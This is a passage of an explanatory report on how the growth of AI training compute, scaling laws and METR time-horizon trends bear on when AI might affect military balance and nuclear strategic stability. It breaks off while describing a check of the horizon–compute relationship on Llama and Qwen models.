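# Model scale and the timing of military and strategic AI risks

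## What is being timed: from larger models to strategic risk

Developers build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over text, code and other data. Models built with more of this arithmetic have generally been more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the amount used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Armed forces have started to use AI, and scholars of international relations are asking whether it could upset relations between nuclear-armed states.

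Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that "computing needs set timescales" in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders. Technology and economics limit how fast computing can grow, so analysts can at least roughly project its growth. If they also knew how much computing a dangerous capability required, they could estimate when it would arrive. That inference involves many steps, though, and much of the disagreement about dates is over which step is slowest.

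### Scale, size and compute

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the developer feeds the network pieces of text (tokens, each a word or part of one), compares its prediction with what actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard rule of thumb connects the two:

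training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, help developers choose. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data, and that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and needed less compute to run.

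Compute can increase without models getting bigger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that the leading models after GPT-4 had around 400 billion parameters or fewer, nearly a tenfold reduction. The estimate relies on prices and running speeds because most developers keep model sizes secret. Anyone using parameter counts to time AI progress would have recorded a decline over this period.

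Better methods complicate the count further because they let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Scientific American reports that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it. Such gains are usually called algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also includes improvements in data and training technique under that term.

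Researchers combine the two sources of growth in one figure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. If a developer triples its training compute while better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises sixfold. Using a single multiplier for efficiency is a simplification, because the gain from an algorithm may depend on how much compute a developer has to use with it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small compute budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger.

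Developers also choose how much compute to use at each stage. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from general data. Post-training then refines the model, now in large part by rewarding it for solving problems. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, including any reasoning it does before it answers.

GPT-5 illustrates how these trade off. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at coding and search. New post-training techniques had made much of the pre-training unnecessary. In Epoch's rough illustration, they cut the pre-training needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training held at $2 million. A chip shortage also contributed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*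 reports that continuing the old scaling trend would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. Although OpenAI's final training run probably shrank in 2025, its total compute probably grew once experimental compute, the computation used for research trials, is included. Epoch estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The pause in large runs was short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview reported by PC Gamer that the model was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 processors.

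Inference compute also makes it harder to date a capability. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can do many tasks they fail at low reasoning effort if given enough computation, so a model's abilities are not fixed when its training ends. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that rules such as the EU AI Act, which sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, rely on a link between training and capability that the shift to inference may be weakening.

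### Time horizon

Compute is an input, so dating a capability also requires a measure of what models can do. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

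METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This does not mean that GPT-5 can work unattended for that long, or that it has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and only cybersecurity is close to a military skill. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models did worse on messier work. In May 2026, when it added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

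### Stability, retaliation, racing and prevention

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that in a stable situation it should occur only if it is deliberate. Suppose two states with well-hidden missiles clash at a border. Neither could disarm the other by firing first, so both can wait for better information.

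Waiting is safe because of second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a rival attacks first. The standard example is submarines that carry ballistic missiles, which three NATO countries and Russia rely on because they are hard to find. Mobile land-based missile launchers serve the same purpose.

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. But armed forces also routinely replace old equipment, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether the present competition in AI is an arms race or ordinary modernisation. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon. They accept,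 however, that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

A preventive attack is one a state makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Pre-emption, strictly speaking, means striking because the enemy seems about to strike, but writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.

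### From compute to the balance between states

The argument that larger models bring strategic danger runs along a chain:

training compute → general capability → militarily useful capability → fielding → effect on the balance between states

The early links are the best documented. Pruet and colleagues observe that marked improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to come together, so whoever reaches one threshold first will probably reach many. Some of these general gains are militarily useful with little adaptation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this general-purpose model could work out the logic of software without seeing its source code, solving 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt, against 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test it found and used two previously unknown security holes. A military cyber unit would want those skills. Other uses take some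 adaptation. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

Armed forces field a capability when they use it in operations, and the fielding lag is the time from its first demonstration to that use. The Belfer Center's examples include Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to identify targets in surveillance data, and MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that Ukraine used to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. These examples show that armies do field AI, but they reveal little about how quickly armies would field a new general-purpose model, because Maven began with image-recognition networks and MetaConstellation is a tool for integrating data.

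The last link is the least certain, since a fielded system can win battles without changing the nuclear balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that knows where its opponent's nuclear weapons are can strike with a much lower risk of retaliation. Horowitz replies, in effect, that knowing where a mobile missile launcher is at one moment is not enough. The attacker has to track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their locations to its own forces and hit them before they move. Both points seem right, so locating the weapons is necessary for a disarming strike but far from sufficient.

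AI might also affect the strategic balance indirectly, by speeding up military science. Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. They mean this as an illustration and decline to predict timelines. The thought experiment also assumes that building and testing sensors at sea would speed up as much as the desk work.

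### Four dates, in no fixed order

The question of when AI will change the strategic balance could refer to four different dates: when someone demonstrates a capability, when armed forces field it, when rivals come to believe in it, and when the balance actually shifts.

In older cases, militaries were often slow to believe in a new technology. The American engineer Robert Fulton proposed a submarine to the British Admiralty roughly a century before the First World War, when German submarines did what he had pictured. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature by the start of the American Civil War, but leading Union generals did not trust them and preferred their men to use muzzle-loaders. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. The opposite is a period of hype, when people credit a technology with more than it can do.

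States may well come to believe that AI confers strategic power before it does. AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman play at the board game Go in 2016, was not a weapon and belonged to a private company. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research indicating that Chinese military researchers nonetheless consistently connected AlphaGo with the power of the American state. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

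Such beliefs can have effects before any weapon exists because the decisions they influence depend on expectations about the future. A preventive attack makes sense only while the rival is still weak, so a government considering one has to act on a forecast. A navy whose submarines take decades to plan and build has to prepare for the sensors it expects. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give one country a decisive and lasting advantage over all others, but they warn that the risk of preventive action could rise if adversaries perceived American AI as a severe enough threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Rivals can therefore disagree widely about who is ahead, and even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

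Uncertainty can also make reassurance easier. Patell and Guest argue that this happens when a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. For Pruet and colleagues, much depends on whether a government thinks it has time to respond, because believing so is stabilising. It is therefore more dangerous for a government to believe that a rival's breakthrough is imminent than to believe that AI is powerful in general.

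The balance could also shift unnoticed. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation unaware that hackers have already compromised its systems. It might then fight a war it would have avoided had it known.

### Three answers to the question of timing

One view is that a dangerous capability arrives once training runs use enough compute, and that the remaining steps to strategic risk follow fairly soon. As an illustration, Pruet and colleagues mention the possibility that AI able to match people at most mental work needs a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. If training runs grow fivefold each year, one that large is just under five years away.

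Others hold that the timing of these risks depends mainly on military adoption. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that what AI does for an armed force depends less on the technology itself than on how well the institution absorbs it. Horowitz similarly calls technological leadership "less than half the battle" for military power.

The remaining answer is that physical and political limits set the date. Small underwater vehicles can carry only limited power, and signals travel poorly through seawater. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Governments can also refuse to let machines make certain decisions, as the United States did in 2022 when it committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. If these limits set the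 date, larger models would bring it forward only to the extent that they helped loosen the limits.

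## How fast training compute is growing, and what could slow it

Training compute is growing fivefold a year, while sales of new AI chips, measured by computing power, are growing only 2.5-fold. A hundredfold increase in training compute would take about 2.9 years at the first rate and 5.0 years at the second. Anyone who uses compute requirements to estimate when a military capability will arrive therefore has to judge how long training compute can keep growing faster than chip sales.

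### What a scaling law predicts

Before a large training run, a developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data, and cannot recover the compute if the choice is a bad one. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, calls this "a one-shot decision under a fixed compute budget". Developers prepare by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the full budget. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance this way, from models that used no more than a thousandth of its compute.

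As a rule of thumb, training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

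For the error, the DeepMind researchers who built Chinchilla fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The researchers estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

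For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For Gopher, which is larger but had only 300 billion training tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.032 relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller training set raises it by 0.088.

Training Chinchilla with a hundred times the compute, by making the model ten times larger and using ten times the text, would lower its loss from 1.94 to 1.81. The typical probability it assigns to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 16%. Later fits produced somewhat different constants but the same pattern, in which each hundredfold increase in compute removes roughly half of the error that training can still remove.

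The advice that developers draw from scaling laws has changed more than the basic curve. OpenAI's 2020 paper recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model would be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times the data. GPT-3, from the same year, had just 1.7 training tokens per parameter, according to the teaching site Clawdemy. The Chinchilla paper recommended about 20. Many developers have since gone well past 20, because they pay to run a model every time somebody uses it. A model a third of the size, trained on nine times the text, performs about as well. It takes three times the compute to train but costs roughly a third as much to run.

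### Why a lower error does not date a skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Very little of that text involves, say, finding a flaw in a military network, so a model could get much better at this with almost no change in its loss.

A model's reliability per step might improve steadily, yet a tester who recorded only whether it finished long tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it will finish 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it will finish 95% of the time. Measuring the separate steps would give some warning, provided the tester knew which steps mattered.

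More compute can also add little skill. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought its large pre-trained model GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had more pre-training than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" without the better algorithms its rivals had been paying for.

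### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they found ways to apply reinforcement learning at scale, rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers, often after long reasoning.

Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute with these methods was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Since post-training was about a hundredth of the compute budget, this gain took very little extra compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. Once the two stages use equal compute, however, tripling post-training compute doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected in September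 2025 that the rapid growth in post-training compute could not last much more than another year, and that developers would go back to larger training runs.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute did not speed up to match, so a forecast based on the older relationship between compute and capability would have predicted that models this capable would arrive later than they did.

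Longer reasoning also uses chips that could otherwise train models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens was apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better hardware and software for producing tokens help somewhat. The same page reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The current growth rates

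Epoch AI's figures, as of November 2026, are these:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | about 7 months |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Building a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years.

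These growth rates are reasonably consistent. If developers spend 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, training compute grows about fivefold. The largest cloud companies are raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and multiplying that 1.7-fold increase by the same 1.49-fold gain per dollar gives the 2.5-fold growth in new chips.

The fivefold rate is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, and has little data on closed models after early 2025. The cost figures also conflict. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the cost of the most expensive known run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, well short of 3.5-fold. Either the growth of the largest runs has slowed or the database lacks the costs of the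 newest ones. It is hard to tell which, because most developers keep their costs secret.

Growth in chip supply has certainly slowed since 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia ships its next generation of chips, Rubin, in volume.

### Why runs cannot outgrow the chip supply for ever

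The compute in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how good they are and how long they run. If runs stay the same length, a developer's training compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI computing power only if the developer uses a larger share of that supply. With training compute growing fivefold a year and the supply growing 2.5-fold, the share has to double every year. A developer that used 1% of the world's AI computing power for a training run today would need 64% of it in six years and more than all of it in seven.

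Leading AI developers still have room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the working total at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and various cloud customers. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock was growing threefold. In the report's illustration, two leading companies that start with a combined 20% and sustain these growth rates would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

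After that, the leading developers can grow only about as fast as chip production. You calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US GDP. You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

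A slowdown would still leave a lot of growth. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add to their stock of chips, each new generation of chips would be better, and researchers could keep improving algorithms. But a developer also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, so it cannot use all of them for one training run. Chip supply could therefore start to limit the largest runs well before the leading companies hold most of the world's chips.

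### Why runs may stop getting longer

Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that there will be no benefit in extending runs beyond about nine months.

The reason is the cost of starting too early. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it waits before starting, it can use better chips and better algorithms, but it has less time left to use them. Let g be the continuous yearly rate at which chips and algorithms together improve. A run that lasts t years up to the deadline then delivers effective compute in proportion to

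t × e^(−gt)

which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

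Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the optimal training run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the optimal run would last under six months. The argument is strongest when a developer has to settle on its methods at the start. But Epoch AI thinks engineers can add new chips partway through a run, and a developer can also apply new post-training methods to an older base model.

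Once training runs stop getting longer, the same growth in chips per run would increase training compute about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would then run out of room to add chips sooner.

### Power, chips, data and money

A training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4 would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that this would take 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips running for about 100 days and drawing ten gigawatts. The largest data centres today are approaching one gigawatt. The power of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace a single site would reach ten gigawatts in the second half of 2029. If training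 runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, one this large would be due in spring 2028.

The developer could get around this by drawing four gigawatts at one site for 250 days, which is close to the nine-month limit. That would be possible by about mid-2028. It could also link several data centres, at some loss of efficiency. Power therefore seems more likely to delay the trend by a year or so than to stop it.

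Construction plans suggest that the largest AI data centers will grow more slowly through January 2028. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month. Analysts commonly measure capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. The largest site now, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, 14 months later. That is a doubling about every eleven months. Large sites take around two years to build, so work on any rival that will open by then has probably begun. However, Epoch AI's database covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing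 power, so a larger site could be missing from it.

The supply of chips and data leaves more room for growth. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip production would allow a training run of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030, or 200 to 10,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. It also estimated a supply of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens, including images, video and audio, enough for a run of at least 6 × 10^28 FLOP. A developer who increases model size and data in equal proportion needs only ten times the data to use a hundred times the compute. Data for post-training may run short first, because people have to build the good problems and realistic software environments that models train on.

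It is harder to judge how much a shortage of money could slow growth. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five big technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year, so they would have to draw on savings or outside finance. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even so, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic in August concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In the longer run, money is probably the most important limit, because companies with enough of it can build power stations and chip factories, but nobody can more than double a trillion-dollar budget every year for long.

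*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security, projected training runs about 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s, even with such a limit on spending. Grok 4's training run was about 25 times larger than GPT-4's. The remaining fortyfold increase would take until late 2027 if compute grows fivefold a year, and until mid-2029 if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

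All these estimates leave out deliberate interference. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as resources that a state can build up at home and try to degrade in a rival, citing Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. Their model is qualitative and gives no dates. In it, each resource takes a different time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for the electricity to run them.

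### Why model size stopped tracking progress

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's last attempt at the time to improve its models mainly through more pre-training. The turn to reinforcement learning then gave developers a reason to prefer smaller models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem. With a larger model, each attempt takes more compute and experiments take longer. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals to release a model soon, and Epoch AI concludes that applying the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time or more experimental compute than the company could spare.

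Parameter counts have also become ambiguous, because many large models are now sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for any one token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters but uses 288 billion at a time. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so the rule of thumb gives the right compute only when applied to those. The imagined run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, for example, would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

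xAI's models show how loosely size can follow the order of release. Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 4, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports. But Grok 4.5, which came after Grok 4, has 1.5 trillion, according to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), a blog post about one of Musk's announcements. If both figures are right, xAI halved the size of its model from one version to the later one.

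Total training compute is a better guide than size, but it has a similar weakness. The fivefold trend follows the models with the most compute, which often have not been the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Training compute is also getting harder to count, because a developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. Epoch AI includes the pre-training of a base model in its totals but records fine-tuning separately.

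### Did the largest runs of 2026 return to the trend?

OpenAI returned to larger training runs, as Epoch AI had expected. The company said it trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It has not published the model's size or training compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to give details about size and architecture beyond the figure of more than 100,000 processors.

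By a rough estimate, 100,000 Blackwell chips doing 8-bit arithmetic would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days and 3.8 × 10^27 in nine months. This uses the chip speed Epoch AI assumes, with 30% of that speed going into useful work. With 16-bit arithmetic, the totals would be about half as large. Grok 4, the largest earlier training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

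If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Fourfold growth would have given about 2.5 × 10^27. Under the 8-bit assumption, Astra's run would have had to last about eight months to reach the first total and about six to reach the second. Astra therefore probably used several times more training compute than Grok 4, and may have been on the trend or somewhat below it.

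PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were plans to bring 400,000 processors online after Astra. If OpenAI used all of them for one training run of the same length, its compute would rise fourfold even without better chips.

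## Models that turn compute growth into capability dates

A planner who knew that OpenAI's next training run would be four times larger would still not know what the new model could do. Forecasters have two main ways to estimate when AI will reach a given capability. They can plot measured ability over time and extend the trend, or they can estimate how ability depends on compute and then forecast compute. The two methods give similar dates if compute keeps growing at its past rate, but different dates if that growth slows or if AI starts to do a large share of AI research.

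### METR's time-horizon series

METR sets the length of most of the tasks behind its time horizons by taking the geometric mean of the times of people who completed them successfully. These people are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was shorter for recent models, at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

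Some of that speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set raised GPT-5's time horizon from about 2.3 to 3.6 hours and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The choice of period affects the forecast dates considerably. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would take five more doublings.

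| Trend extended | Doubling time | One-month horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of about two doublings, or nine months at the middle rate.

Newer models are even harder to measure. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and it timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the rest. Once a model passes nearly everything, the result depends on a few long tasks of uncertain length. For this reason, METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the series became least informative as models approached the month-long tasks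 whose completion by AI forecasters most wanted to predict.

Capability dates differ by type of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field were a hundredth of the software horizon and doubled every 131 days, it would trail by about 2.4 years. Separate studies measure time horizons for cyber attacks. METR also found that models did much worse when people judged the whole work than when a program scored it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to posts that treat the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce, a conclusion the benchmark does little to support.

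### A steeper line after reasoning models

A faster recent trend could be an accident of which models and tasks METR included. To check this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability. It fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well curves fitted to earlier data predicted later data.

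Progress had sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described this progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The remaining measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models much for work under those limits. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Much military work, such as judging what an adversary intends, can't be checked so quickly, and AI progress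 on it may not have accelerated nearly as much.

Forecast dates depend on the shape of the curve being extended. Two straight lines imply that progress shifted to a faster, steady pace. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted the data nearly as well, and extending them gives much earlier dates for later milestones. Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

### How the horizon depends on compute

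None of these trends includes compute, so none of them can tell a forecaster what happens if compute slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, supplied the missing link with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon and C is training compute. A measures how good the algorithms are, as a multiplier on training compute, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. In the other equation, dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experimental compute helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

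Writing g for a growth rate, the equation for Y gives

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

To find g_A, divide the equation for algorithms by A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute speeds up progress, while each improvement already made slows it down. The growth rate is steady when the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

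g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms get most of the way to this balance within months when compute is growing as quickly as it is now. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research and development (R&D) compute, R, the result is

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ has been constant, because both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving compute's exponential growth rate would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen. If R&D compute slowed from fivefold growth a year to 2.5-fold, the current growth rate of new chip supply, the doubling time would be about twelve months.

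They estimate γ at about 0.454 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer if algorithms don't change. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, algorithms eventually improve about ninefold and the horizon becomes 7.7 times longer. So more than half the benefit of scaling comes directly from training compute, and the rest comes from better algorithms.

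### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when their horizons are plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

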